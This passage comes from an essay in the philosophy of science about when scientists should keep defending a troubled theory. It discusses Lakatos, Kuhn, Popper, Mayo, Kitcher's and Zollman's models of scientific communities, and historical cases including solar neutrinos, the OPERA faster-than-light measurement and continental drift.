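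The case is also hard to reconcile with Lakatos's own definitions. The solution was a side effect of research on radioactivity, which Lakatos called a different and distant programme. Prout's supporters had few confirmed new predictions for most of the fifty years between Stas's verdict and Soddy's discovery, so their programme was degenerating. If even they had no reason to stop, it is hard to see what anyone should do on learning that a programme is degenerating.

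### Feyerabend's question about the deadline

Lakatos told scientists to wait before judging a programme that seems to be degenerating, because it may be at the start of a long advance. Feyerabend otherwise liked Lakatos's account, but his main objection concerned how long they should wait. If Lakatos set a deadline, his own argument against rejecting a theory at its first failure would apply again, because somebody who had waited ten years could ask for an eleventh. If he set none, scientists could stay with any programme forever without breaking his rule. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards were a "verbal ornament".

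Part of Lakatos's answer to Feyerabend was already in his essay, where he argued that degeneration was not a sufficient reason to drop a programme. He thought scientists had an objective reason to drop one when a rival explained everything it had explained and also predicted new facts that observers confirmed. Even then its supporters may revive it, so scientists often recognise an experiment as decisive only decades later. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his two-slit experiment had decided between the wave and particle theories of light, but physicists agreed only after Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further. Lakatos denied that this left scientists free to do anything, since they can fairly routinely use experiments to decide between successive versions of the same programme. That is true, but it does not answer Feyerabend's question, which was about whole programmes.

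In 1971 Lakatos replied more directly that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how badly it is doing and don't deceive themselves about the risk they are taking. He added that journal editors could refuse to publish their papers and foundations could refuse them money.

Lakatos's answer is better than Feyerabend's objection suggests, because it separates what a scientist may work on from what colleagues should believe or fund. A chemist could have backed Prout in 1880 without being stubborn, provided he or she admitted how little the programme had recently achieved. But editors and foundations still have to decide when to stop supporting a programme, and Lakatos gave them no more help than he had given the scientists. An editor who followed his advice in 1886 might well have rejected Crookes's paper, which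 contained the correct guess that atomic weights are averages, though Crookes could have published it in the chemical journal he edited.

Supporters can also dispute which facts count in a theory's favour. Lakatos counted mainly new facts, but John Stuart Mill had asked in 1843 why a fact should support a theory more if it was predicted before it was known. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. Lakatos therefore allowed an old fact to count as new if a theory gave it a new interpretation. This lets Einstein's success count, as it should, but it also makes it easier for supporters of a failing programme to claim new discoveries.

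Lakatos also had to rule out saving a theory by adding an unrelated prediction, for example that a certain hill contains tin. If miners found tin there, the new version of the theory would have correctly predicted a new fact. He therefore required any addition to be connected with the rest of the theory by more than the word "and". He admitted that this brought back some of the vagueness he had criticised in Duhem, who thought scientists should give up a theory when repairs had made it too complicated.

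### Is a breakdown any vaguer than a refutation?

Watkins's objection to Kuhn was that nobody knows when a theory stops supporting puzzle-solving adequately. He concluded that people can apply Kuhn's idea only in hindsight, by declaring that a theory must have been in intolerable trouble because scientists abandoned it. Scientists therefore can't use it to decide when to stop defending a theory.

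An episode Lakatos described supports Kuhn's reply that refutation is just as uncertain. In September 1694 Newton, who was working on his theory of the Moon, visited the Astronomer Royal, John Flamsteed. Some of Flamsteed's data contradicted the theory, so Newton told him to reinterpret them and explained exactly how. Flamsteed went back to his observations and wrote to Newton the next month, accepting a correction of about 20 arcseconds in certain cases. Newton also taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light.

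Flamsteed's data depended on theories about the atmosphere and the Earth's motion, and Newton was entitled to question them. Lakatos called this an appeal against the experimenter's verdict. He admitted that an appeal can only postpone the decision, because somebody must eventually accept one set of theories or the other.

Watkins still had a point about history, because Kuhn could not say in advance how much trouble would count as a breakdown. It is therefore hard to imagine what evidence could show that scientists had replaced a theory that was working well.

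### Mayo: finding out what went wrong

Scientists who can find out why a prediction failed have less need of a deadline for giving up their theory. Mayo (1996), in *Ducks, Rabbits, and Normal Science*, rebuilds Kuhn's account around this idea. She argues that Kuhn's puzzles are hypotheses, such as the guess that something in their feed made rats fat, and that solving a puzzle means testing the hypothesis. She adds that scientists should accept a solution only after it has passed a severe test, which a wrong solution would probably fail. Kuhn only hinted at this requirement. Agreeing on what counts as a solution is not enough, because astrologers could have agreed on rules for scoring horoscopes and still learned nothing.

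The requirement explains why normal scientists rightly hesitate to blame the underlying theory. If they blamed it whenever a proposed solution failed, they would usually be mistaken. But they would also often be mistaken if they blamed an instrument without checking it, or quietly changed the problem. So the requirement limits the excuses a theory's defenders may use, as well as protecting the theory from hasty criticism.

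Astrologers could not meet this standard even when their predictions came true. Mayo points out that these successful predictions were likely to come true even if astrology was false, so a success taught astrologers no more than a failure.

Le Verrier could have explained the extra 38 arcseconds a century in Mercury's motion by supposing that Venus was more than a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, but he rejected this because Venus would then have disturbed the Earth's motion more than it does. On Mayo's account, people stop learning when they can save a theory only by contradicting established values such as Venus's mass, denying effects that experiments have demonstrated, or altering the known error rates of their instruments. Such moves are sometimes justified, but they need evidence of their own. This seems the most useful way to tell when defence becomes stubbornness, because scientists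 can apply it to one excuse at a time, without first judging a whole programme.

Unlike Lakatos, she looks for methods that scientists can use while a question is still open, and she applies them to particular inquiries instead of whole fields. An astronomer can therefore do good science in one inquiry and bad science in another under the same paradigm.

Mayo keeps Kuhn's view that scientists learn most from detailed work on limited problems, and that this work tests large theories most severely. But she thinks he abandoned this view when he discussed revolutions. Kuhn had written that the supporters of rival paradigms argue in a circle, each side using its own paradigm to defend itself. Mayo sees no reason why they must. If a field's own standards have established that an anomaly is real, scientists in that field can't dismiss the anomaly when a rival paradigm appears without giving up those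 standards.

Mayo's example is Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion. In a book chapter that expands her argument, she explains that Perrin showed the particles wander in the way mathematicians already expected from simple games of chance. Even supporters of classical thermodynamics could follow this comparison, and they conceded after their other explanations had failed ordinary tests.

She keeps Popper's demand for severe tests and his view that scientists can find a theory wrong before they have a better one. Kuhn denied this view, she argues, because he confused rejecting a theory with ceasing to work on it. She also thinks Popper gave no good reason to believe that a false theory would have failed his tests. A large theory has too many possible alternatives to rule out, most of which nobody has thought of, whereas a scientist can often rule out one particular error. Popper might not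 have minded her attention to small problems. He once answered Kuhn that an engineer who has to install central heating in unusual conditions is working as a scientist if he proposes solutions and eliminates errors.

Her standard handles Prout's hypothesis better than Lakatos's does. Stas severely tested whether the chlorine in his apparatus had an average atomic weight of about 35.5, but nobody had severely tested whether all its atoms weighed the same, because chemical purification would not have separated a mixture of isotopes. Chemists in 1860 therefore had good grounds for accepting this average but not for declaring Prout's hypothesis false.

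Scientists could easily misjudge how severe their tests were. James Clerk Maxwell argued in 1871 that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, scientists already had the means to separate them. Since nobody had managed to, he concluded that all hydrogen molecules must be alike. This was the right kind of argument, but Maxwell overestimated the methods of separation, and sixty years later the American chemist Harold Urey discovered a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as the ordinary one.

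## Can a community combine defenders and critics?

A field can both defend its theory and attack it, because different people can do each. In his 1965 reply to *Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?*, Watkins said that Popper had never denied the value of some dogmatic defence, but that it is healthy only while other people feel free to criticise and test the theory. If everyone felt bound to protect current theories from awkward results, those theories would turn into something like metaphysics.

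Kuhn reached a similar idea in *Reflections on My Critics*. He argued that if scientists all used the same precise procedure to choose between theories or identify a serious anomaly, they would all reach the same decision. Real scientists apply their shared values differently, depending on their personality, education and earlier research. Many critics saw this variation as a weakness in his account, but Kuhn thought it might be vital because even the most careful judgement about a theory can be wrong. He asked, "How else could the group as a whole hedge its bets?"

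Kuhn mentioned one other way in a footnote. If human motivation did not matter, a field could calculate each theory's probability and divide the profession among the theories accordingly. He thought the absurdity of this arrangement proved his point. Philosophers have since done such calculations in earnest, and some of their results support him.

### Different jobs for different scientists

In *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, Rowbottom (2011) argues that the two men reached an impasse because each wanted every scientist to fit a single ideal, which was a critic for Popper and a puzzle-solver for Kuhn. Rowbottom thinks a community needs imagination, puzzle-solving and criticism at the same time, and that different people can supply them. He also divides criticism into attacking a theory, defending it, and evaluating the dispute.

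To show that dogmatists can contribute to criticism, he imagines two scientists who will never give up their incompatible pet theories. When a prediction of their own theory fails, each blames an auxiliary assumption, and each looks for faults in the other's theory. Between them they attack and defend both theories thoroughly, although neither has what Popper called a critical attitude. If everyone were like this there would be a stalemate, so the field also needs people who can judge which theory has done better. A third scientist who is dogmatic about some unrelated theory can do this well. The community as a whole can then criticize any theory, even if every member refuses to question something.

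A stubborn defender may also explore possibilities that a more balanced colleague would dismiss. Rowbottom adds that people differ in temperament, so someone who is good at attacking theories may be bored by puzzles and solve them badly. Puzzle-solvers produce results that attackers and defenders can use.

Rowbottom is a little unfair to Kuhn and Popper. Kuhn's remark about hedging bets is about groups, and so is the condition Watkins proposed on Popper's behalf. Rowbottom also notes that Popper thought science would stop advancing if individual scientists became perfectly impartial and detached. But neither Kuhn nor Popper worked out how a field should divide the tasks of defending and criticizing theories, and Rowbottom credits Feyerabend with suggesting that normal science and criticism should go on at the same time.

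The evaluators are the weak point in this scheme, because in Kuhn's small specialties the only people competent to judge a dispute may have been trained in the theory they are judging. The defenders must also improve the theory. Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who wrote in 1974 that a dogmatic attitude is fruitful only if it leads a scientist to do so.

Rowbottom leaves open how many people should perform each function, but suspects it depends on the talents available and the state of the field. His 2013 sequel, *Kuhn vs. Popper on criticism and dogmatism in science, part II*, illustrates how someone could calculate the balance, given a measure of how well the evidence supports a theory and a set of rules for scientific method.

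### How many people should work on the less promising idea?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already tackled a simpler version of this question in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence gives the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's chemistry 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the two numbers. If every chemist is rational and believes the more probable theory, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news arrives. Kitcher thinks a ruler who wanted chemistry to find the truth would be dismayed, and would prefer some chemists to be slower to see which theory was ahead.

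He works this out for chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. More people improve a method's chances, but each additional person helps less than the one before. If n people use a method, Kitcher supposes that its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers improve it. He also assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the chance that the community finds the answer is the sum of the two.

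Suppose that there are 20 chemists, that p is 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, and that k is 0.2 for both. If all 20 use method I, the last person to join adds only about 0.002 to its chance of success. The same person working alone on method II would add 0.054. The community should therefore keep moving people to method II until a further move would gain nothing. With N chemists in all, the best number for method I is

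N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k),

which here is 11.7, or 12 in whole people.

| Chemists on method I | Chemists on method II | Chance that I succeeds | Chance that II succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.589 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.760 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.546 | 0.239 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.519 | 0.259 | 0.778 |

In the best division, two-fifths of the chemists use a method that everyone agrees is half as promising as the other. If every chemist chose the better method, method I, their chance of finding the answer would fall by a fifth. But with these numbers, a group of four or fewer chemists should all use method I.

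Kitcher then asks what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize, and everyone who used the successful method had an equal chance of getting it. A chemist on a crowded method would share that chance with many others, so some would move to method II to improve their own odds. They would settle at 15 on method I and 5 on method II, where nobody could gain by switching. This division is much better than the one the high-minded chemists reached, though not quite the best.

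Selfishness works less well when a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose, following another of Kitcher's formulas, that each method needs six people to reach its full chance of success and that the first one or two achieve little. When all 20 chemists use method I, each has a 3 per cent chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to the other method alone would have about a 2.2 per cent chance, so nobody switches. If two switched together, each would have a 3.9 per cent chance, and others would follow until both methods had enough people. The community's chance of success would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. Kitcher concludes that it can help if the head of a laboratory can take graduate students along to a new project.

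Kitcher extends the argument to theories. If everyone works on the more probable of two theories, the field gains most if that theory is true and wastes its effort if it is false. If scientists split between the two, they give up some of the possible gain to avoid that waste. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and settling the question after splitting is worth half as much as if everyone had worked on the true theory from the start. By his formula, splitting is better if a true theory with enough workers has more than a one-in-five chance of overcoming its anomalies.

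This result depends on his optimistic assumption that only a true theory can overcome all its anomalies. It also helps explain why Kitcher was grateful to people like Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents.

The chemists on method II do not have to be dogmatic. They can recognise that their method is less promising, as Lakatos wanted supporters of a failing programme to do. Kitcher mentions stubbornness and personal or national loyalty as other motives that might keep people on an unpopular project, but the calculation does not depend on them. So if Kitcher is right, a field needs some tenacity but can get it without dogmatism.

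The main weakness of the model is its assumption that prize-seekers can estimate each method's chances and how those chances change as people join. Kitcher defends this as the same kind of idealisation that philosophers make when they assign exact probabilities to theories. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his own research, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon made small changes to two key assumptions in models of this kind and found that the scientists in them behaved quite differently. The basic point that returns diminish still holds despite this criticism, but it is less certain that ambition will lead real scientists close to the best division.

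### Scientists who learn from one another

Kitcher's chemists know from the start which method is better. Scientists usually have to find out by trying both, and they may stop trying one of them too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman thought this had happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 Palmer, an American gastroenterologist, examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria were living in their stomachs. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers gave up the old idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not publish his results, and the authorities later fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979. He and Barry Marshall eventually convinced their colleagues that it causes most ulcers, and the two won a Nobel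 Prize in 2005.

On Zollman's account, nobody had behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and people had good reason to believe it. But nearly all of them believed it at once, so hardly anyone kept collecting the evidence that would have shown it was wrong.

Zollman's work belongs to network epistemology, which Zollman (2025) defines as the study of how the structure of social networks affects the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the basic model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. In Zollman's 2010 version, each simulated scientist does the following in every round:

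1. Choose the method that currently seems more likely to succeed.
2. Try it 1,000 times and count the successes.
3. Share the count with certain colleagues.
4. Use Bayes's theorem to revise beliefs about both methods in the light of all the counts received.

One method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. The scientists do not know these rates and begin with different random opinions. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether they had all settled on the better method.

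The problem is hard because chance easily hides such a small difference. In 1,000 trials, the better method succeeds on average one more time than the worse one, but luck typically moves each count by about 16. Telling the methods apart with reasonable confidence would take about two million trials of each. Also, the scientists learn about a method only while somebody is using it. If an unlucky run persuades them all to drop the better method, they get no more results from it and may never discover their mistake.

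Zollman compared groups in which everyone shares results with everyone else, groups arranged in a ring so that each scientist hears from only two neighbours, and groups in which one central person hears from all. The rings found the better method most often and the fully connected groups least often. A misleading result immediately reaches everyone in a fully connected group, but it reaches only a few people in a ring, and the rest keep testing the method it seemed to discredit.

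He then made the scientists more stubborn by giving them firmer initial beliefs. Each scientist starts as if they had already seen some successes and failures. A scientist who starts with two of each and one who starts with 3,500 of each both expect a success rate of 50 per cent. After 450 successes in 1,000 new trials, the first expects about 45 per cent and the second 49.4 per cent.

When Zollman allowed starting numbers of several thousand, the fully connected groups of seven became much more reliable, because a few misleading results no longer changed everyone's mind. The rings became less reliable because their members were both stubborn and poorly informed, and many rings had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counted these groups as failures, so his deadline accounts for part of the drop in reliability. But a field that takes longer than that does little to help people waiting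 for an effective treatment. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning that its members should disagree long enough to test the alternatives properly and then agree.

These stubborn scientists are tenacious but not dogmatic. They accept every result they receive and revise their beliefs by the same rule as everyone else. They need more evidence than others do, but enough evidence will always change their minds.

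### A little confirmation bias

Scientists who ignore unwelcome results are a better test of whether dogmatism can be useful. Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, present a simpler version of a model they published in 2024. They start from Zollman's type of model, with the same success rates of 50 and 49.9 per cent, and let everyone share results with the whole group. But the scientists may reject what colleagues report. Each works out how probable a reported result was, given his or her current beliefs. If that probability is λ, the scientist accepts the report with probability

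λᵗ,

where t measures the strength of the bias. When t is 0, everyone accepts everything. When λ is 0.1, a scientist accepts the report 56 per cent of the time if t is 0.25, and 32 per cent of the time if t is 0.5. Scientists always accept their own results.

Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with the strength of the bias, t, between 0 and 0.75. The stronger the bias, the more often the group settled on the better method. Scientists who preferred that method were slower to abandon it after disappointing reports, so the group kept testing both methods for longer, but it also took longer to agree. Without bias, all the groups agreed within 10,000 rounds. With t at 0.75, a few per cent had still not agreed after 30,000.

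In their 2024 paper, Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a harsher rule, under which scientists always reject a report if its probability falls below some threshold. Some groups then split permanently, because scientists who preferred the worse method found the evidence for the better one so improbable that they never accepted any of it. As the threshold rose, fewer groups agreed on the better method, and at high thresholds fewer individual scientists ended up preferring it.

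The milder rule roughly corresponds to tenacity and the harsher one to dogmatism. Under the milder rule, a scientist always has some chance of accepting a result, so persistent evidence eventually changes everyone's mind, but the harsher rule can leave a scientist unable to be persuaded by any colleague's evidence. Moderate reluctance to accept unwelcome results helped these groups, while complete refusal harmed them.

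It is less clear that the bias itself produces the benefit. Each report covers 1,000 trials, so any exact number of successes is improbable. Even someone who is sure that a method succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only about 0.025. With t at 0.5, this person would accept a report of 500 successes about 16 per cent of the time, and a more surprising report of 532 about 6 per cent of the time. Someone who knows almost nothing about a method finds every number about equally improbable, and would accept any report only about 3 per cent of the time. So scientists in this model ignore most of what their colleagues tell them, including reports that support their views. Some of the improvement may therefore come from poor communication, as in Zollman's rings. To separate the two causes, one could compare these scientists with others who ignore the same share of reports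 at random.

Other models give similar results. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, simulated agents watch one another's choices and rewards and give more weight to what confirms their preferences. A moderate bias helped groups under a wide range of conditions. Beyond a certain strength of bias, groups with plentiful resources could do either well or badly, and small groups became polarised. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue that many apparently different arrangements can help by delaying agreement long enough for a group to find a better solution. These include reluctance to change, errors in passing on information and sparse networks.

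### When the effect disappears

Rosenstock and her colleagues tested how far Zollman's results depend on the numbers he chose. They repeated his earlier, slightly simpler simulations at least 10,000 times for each setting, comparing rings with fully connected groups. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the rings' advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 per cent. When the better method succeeded 52.5 per cent or more of the time, the advantage disappeared, and both kinds of group nearly always found the better method, though the rings took longer.

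Larger groups also needed isolation less. With 100 scientists and Zollman's tiny difference between the methods, the fully connected groups succeeded 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the rings succeeded 100 per cent of the time but took 1,977 rounds. On these figures, one of Kuhn's specialist communities of about a hundred people would gain very little by communicating less.

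The advantage was greatest when few scientists, with little data, were comparing methods that were almost equally good. Choosing a drug that cures 499 patients in 1,000 over one that cures 500 makes little difference to any one patient. Gabriel and O'Connor defend using such small differences to represent problems that are hard for real people, since a simulated scientist would solve most other two-way choices too easily. This is reasonable, but it means the models support stubbornness only where evidence is scarce or ambiguous. They too found, in their 2024 paper, that bias added little when the problem was easy.

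Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists sometimes try the method they currently think is worse. When they did this about 5 per cent of the time, eight scientists in a ring did better than eight who shared everything. At 35 per cent, sharing everything was better. Scientists curious enough to keep testing an unpopular idea can safely hear all the evidence against it. This favours Popper's view, because such scientists keep alternatives alive without defending any theory.

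For the same reason, Rosenstock and her colleagues doubt that scientists who are short of good data should share less of it. They would prefer scientists who keep investigating both theories, out of stubbornness or curiosity, or a rule against accepting or rejecting a theory before a certain amount of evidence is available. They still think temporary disagreement is valuable, since that result held in all the models they examined.

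### What normal science would look like in the models

A stubborn scientist helps these simulated groups only because someone else disagrees. The scientists begin with random opinions, so both methods nearly always have supporters at first. With seven scientists, each equally likely to start out preferring either method, all seven start with the worse one in about one run in 128. Kuhn's students, however, all learn one theory from the same textbooks. If that theory is the worse one, making them all more stubborn makes it harder for any of them to abandon it.

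The simulations end with everyone using the same method, which resembles normal science. The models therefore support Kuhn's remark about hedging bets much better than his claim that a whole field should commit to one paradigm. They also support Watkins's condition, since the benefit of defending one method disappears when no one is testing the other.

They do leave some room for Kuhn's argument that using a theory exposes its faults. Suppose everyone uses the worse of two methods because they believe it succeeds 52 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. As results accumulate, they will learn that their method succeeds only 49.9 per cent of the time, and they will switch. But if they expect only 45 per cent from the other method, they will never switch, however exactly they measure their own. Detailed work shows them how good their own method is, but whether they abandon it also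 depends on their opinion of an alternative that nobody is testing.

The simulations omit much of what Kuhn and Popper cared about. Nobody in them invents a theory, and a method's success rate stays the same however long people work on it, whereas the best reason for tenacity is that further work may improve a theory's results, as Clairaut's did for the Moon's apogee. Kitcher's model comes closer, because more work on a method raises its chance of success, but it lacks the learning that Zollman studied. The models also cannot show whether a paradigm lets scientists notice anomalies they would otherwise miss, because every simulated scientist can count successes equally well.

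A field can keep an alternative alive without relying on people who resist evidence. Wu and O'Connor, in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, compare the mechanisms that modellers have proposed, and warn that any of them can do harm if it delays agreement on a successful theory for too long. For organised science, they prefer central funding bodies that pay some people to work on less popular approaches. Everyone can then believe what the evidence supports, including the people paid to investigate something else. The funders must still decide which unpopular approaches to support, and for how long.

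## What does the record of science show?

Research on real science is needed to find out whether persisting with a theory has helped science, because models can show only that it might. Williams complained in 1965 that Kuhn had no hard data on what most scientists do, and that Popper had given few examples to show that scientists ought to behave as he advised. Williams thought that history could not yet support either philosophy.

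Sociologists could have studied scientists directly, but Williams said nobody had done so, and he expected the results to be hard to interpret. He asked whether the opinion of Peter Debye, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, should count the same as that of someone who accurately measures nuclear reactions. He also wondered whether what most scientists do is relevant to what science is in the long run, and he called for "a lot more examples".

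### The selection problem

More examples help only if people choose them fairly. Historians tend to write about scientists who kept a troubled theory and turned out to be right, and to call them patient. They write less about those who kept one and turned out to be wrong, and tend to call them obstinate, though both groups may have behaved the same way on equally good evidence.

Suppose 100 groups of scientists keep working on theories that most of their colleagues have given up, and 10 of the groups turn out to be right. If historians write about all 10, but about only 5 of the 90 that were wrong, their readers will think persistence succeeds two times out of three, when it actually succeeds one time in ten.

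*The puzzle of scientific progress*, a 2026 essay, lists good ideas that met resistance, including John Snow's proposal that contaminated water spreads cholera and Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and concludes that such resistance is a recurring feature of science. That may be so, but scientists also resist many bad ideas, and the essay gives no examples of those. The same selection bias can also make defending a ruling theory look more successful than it is, since Neptune is much more famous than Vulcan.

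Even a hand-picked case can show what the people who found the answer were doing at the time and whether protecting a theory helped them.

### Missing neutrinos from the Sun

In 1964 the astrophysicist John Bahcall and the chemist Raymond Davis proposed a way to test whether the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium. This reaction should release neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Davis put a tank holding 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid about a mile underground in a South Dakota gold mine. Occasionally a neutrino would turn one of the fluid's chlorine atoms into argon, and he expected to extract a few argon atoms a month.

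According to *The Solar Neutrino Problem*, Bahcall and his colleagues predicted a rate of 7.5 ± 3.3 units, where one unit is one reaction per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. In 1968 Davis reported fewer than 3. The shortfall was less than one and a half times the stated uncertainty, so it was not yet much of a refutation. Both figures became more precise over the years, but the gap remained. *Solar neutrinos* (2025) gives the later measurement as 2.56 units, about a third of the refined prediction.

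Davis's test relied on his apparatus and two theories. The standard solar model predicts how many neutrinos the Sun produces. The standard model of particle physics implied that they reach Earth largely unchanged. Davis checked his apparatus by using a neutron source to make argon inside the tank and then recovering it, so the fault probably lay with one of the theories.

Most physicists blamed the solar model. They had a good reason, because the number of neutrinos Davis could detect depends very strongly on the temperature at the Sun's centre. *Neutrino Astrophysics* (2012) gives it as roughly the 22nd power of that temperature. If the centre were only 5 per cent cooler than the model implied, the number would fall to

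0.95²² ≈ 0.32

of the prediction, which would explain the whole shortfall.

In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo proposed instead that some of the neutrinos change on the way into a type that Davis could not detect. Bahcall and Davis recall in *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy* that nearly all the particle physicists they spoke to disbelieved this. The proposal required the types of neutrino to mix far more strongly than the types of quark do, which most theorists thought unlikely. In 1985 Stanislav Mikheyev and Alexei Smirnov showed that matter inside the Sun could convert neutrinos efficiently even if the mixing was weak. Physicists immediately became more sympathetic to the idea, although Davis's tank was still the only source of data. As Feyerabend would have expected, the old anomaly looked more serious because a rival explanation had improved.

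Astronomers then tested the solar model separately, using vibrations of the Sun's surface to work out how fast sound travels inside it. In 1997 the measured speeds matched the model's to within 0.1 per cent. According to *Global Seismology of the Sun* (2016), a model altered to fit Davis's result would have been wrong by about 10 per cent at the centre. On 18 June 2001 physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada announced that they had detected about a third of the expected number of electron neutrinos, the type the Sun produces. By combining their data with a Japanese experiment's, they found that the total number of neutrinos of all types matched the solar model's prediction. The missing neutrinos had changed type. Neutrinos can do this only if some of them have mass, and the standard model of particle physics had assumed that they have none.

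Trust in the solar model had proved justified, but few physicists had shared it. Most had protected the standard model of particle physics, which turned out to need revision. In *Solving the Mystery of the Missing Neutrinos*, Bahcall quotes a letter in which the physicist Sidney Drell told him that the success of the standard model was "too dear to give up". Bahcall found this understandable, because the standard model had passed thousands of laboratory tests and nobody had yet tested the solar model to high precision.

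Protecting the particle theory probably delayed the answer. Bahcall and Davis write that very few people worked on solar neutrinos between 1968 and 1988. At a meeting in 1978, scientists agreed that they needed a gallium detector. It would respond to low-energy neutrinos, whose number Bahcall could calculate more reliably, and so help show which kind of explanation was right. No American agency paid for it, because physicists and astronomers each thought the other field should provide the money. The first gallium results came only in the 1990s, from experiments in Russia and Italy. Some of the delay therefore came from a lack of funding rather than from physicists' beliefs about the particle theory.

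An active critic of either theory would have pushed for the gallium experiment in the 1970s. Bahcall and Davis did so themselves, although Bahcall had built the solar model. Their tenacity helped, and they did not shield the model from tests. But this is their own account, written after they were proved right, and they warn that time and fading memories distort all history.

### Neutrinos faster than light

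In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos went 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust, from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 million nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel that far. The physicist Matt Strassler explained on his blog that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner, so they appeared to be faster than light by about 25 parts in a million.

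This contradicted relativity, and most physicists did not believe it. They also had some direct evidence against it. In 1987 detectors had picked up neutrinos from a star that exploded about 170,000 light years away. At the speed OPERA reported, those neutrinos would have reached Earth about four years before the light from the explosion, but the two arrived within hours of each other. The evidence was not conclusive, because OPERA's neutrinos had more than a thousand times as much energy as those from the star, and a neutrino's speed might depend on its energy.

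Some critics suspected a statistical error, as in *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011). Each burst of protons that produced the neutrinos lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody knew when in the burst a particular neutrino was produced. The OPERA team had compared the arrival times of thousands of neutrinos with the shape of the bursts. Late in 2011 they repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts, which let them time each neutrino, and the results agreed. This made a statistical mistake unlikely, but the new test used the same timing equipment.

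The fault was in that equipment. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team found it. In December 2011 they measured the delay in an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal to the underground detector. It was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February they had traced the difference to an improperly connected cable. Too little light was getting through, so the electronics responded late. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reports that the team had also found a possible fault in a clock, which would have shifted the result in the opposite direction.

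They also used cosmic rays to work out when the fault had begun. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes pass through OPERA and then another detector 160 metres away, and the interval between the two recorded times should stay constant. It had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, so the bad connection had affected all the data. After correction, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a combined uncertainty of about 11, which is consistent with the speed of light. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam*, had meanwhile timed neutrinos from the same source with another detector. In June 2012 CERN announced that the measurements from all four experiments at Gran Sasso were consistent with the speed of light.

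Physicists did not have to be dogmatic to disbelieve the first result. Suppose someone thought there was one chance in 100 that such a complicated measurement contained a timing fault of this size, and one in a million that neutrinos travel faster than light. That person should have thought a fault 10,000 times more likely. The team found the loose cable by measuring the fibre again. A physicist who hoped to overthrow relativity would have wanted the same check, because nobody would have accepted the result without it. Protecting the theory therefore made little difference to the outcome.

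But the bad connection had gone unnoticed for more than three years, and the team found it only after announcing an astonishing result. If a similar fault had cancelled out a real effect, the neutrinos would have seemed to travel at the speed of light, and nobody would have had much reason to inspect the cable. Scientists who look hard for mistakes only when a result is unwelcome will tend to correct the errors that count against their theory and miss the ones that support it. An active critic would also recheck results that agree with the theory.

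### Continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found the same fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists thought the continents had always been where they are now, and many explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. Until the late 1960s, most geologists did not accept that continents move.

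Wegener's critics had strong objections. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but these forces are far too weak. He also relied on poor measurements of longitude to conclude that Greenland was moving many metres a year, hundreds of times too fast. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but he had no way to test it.

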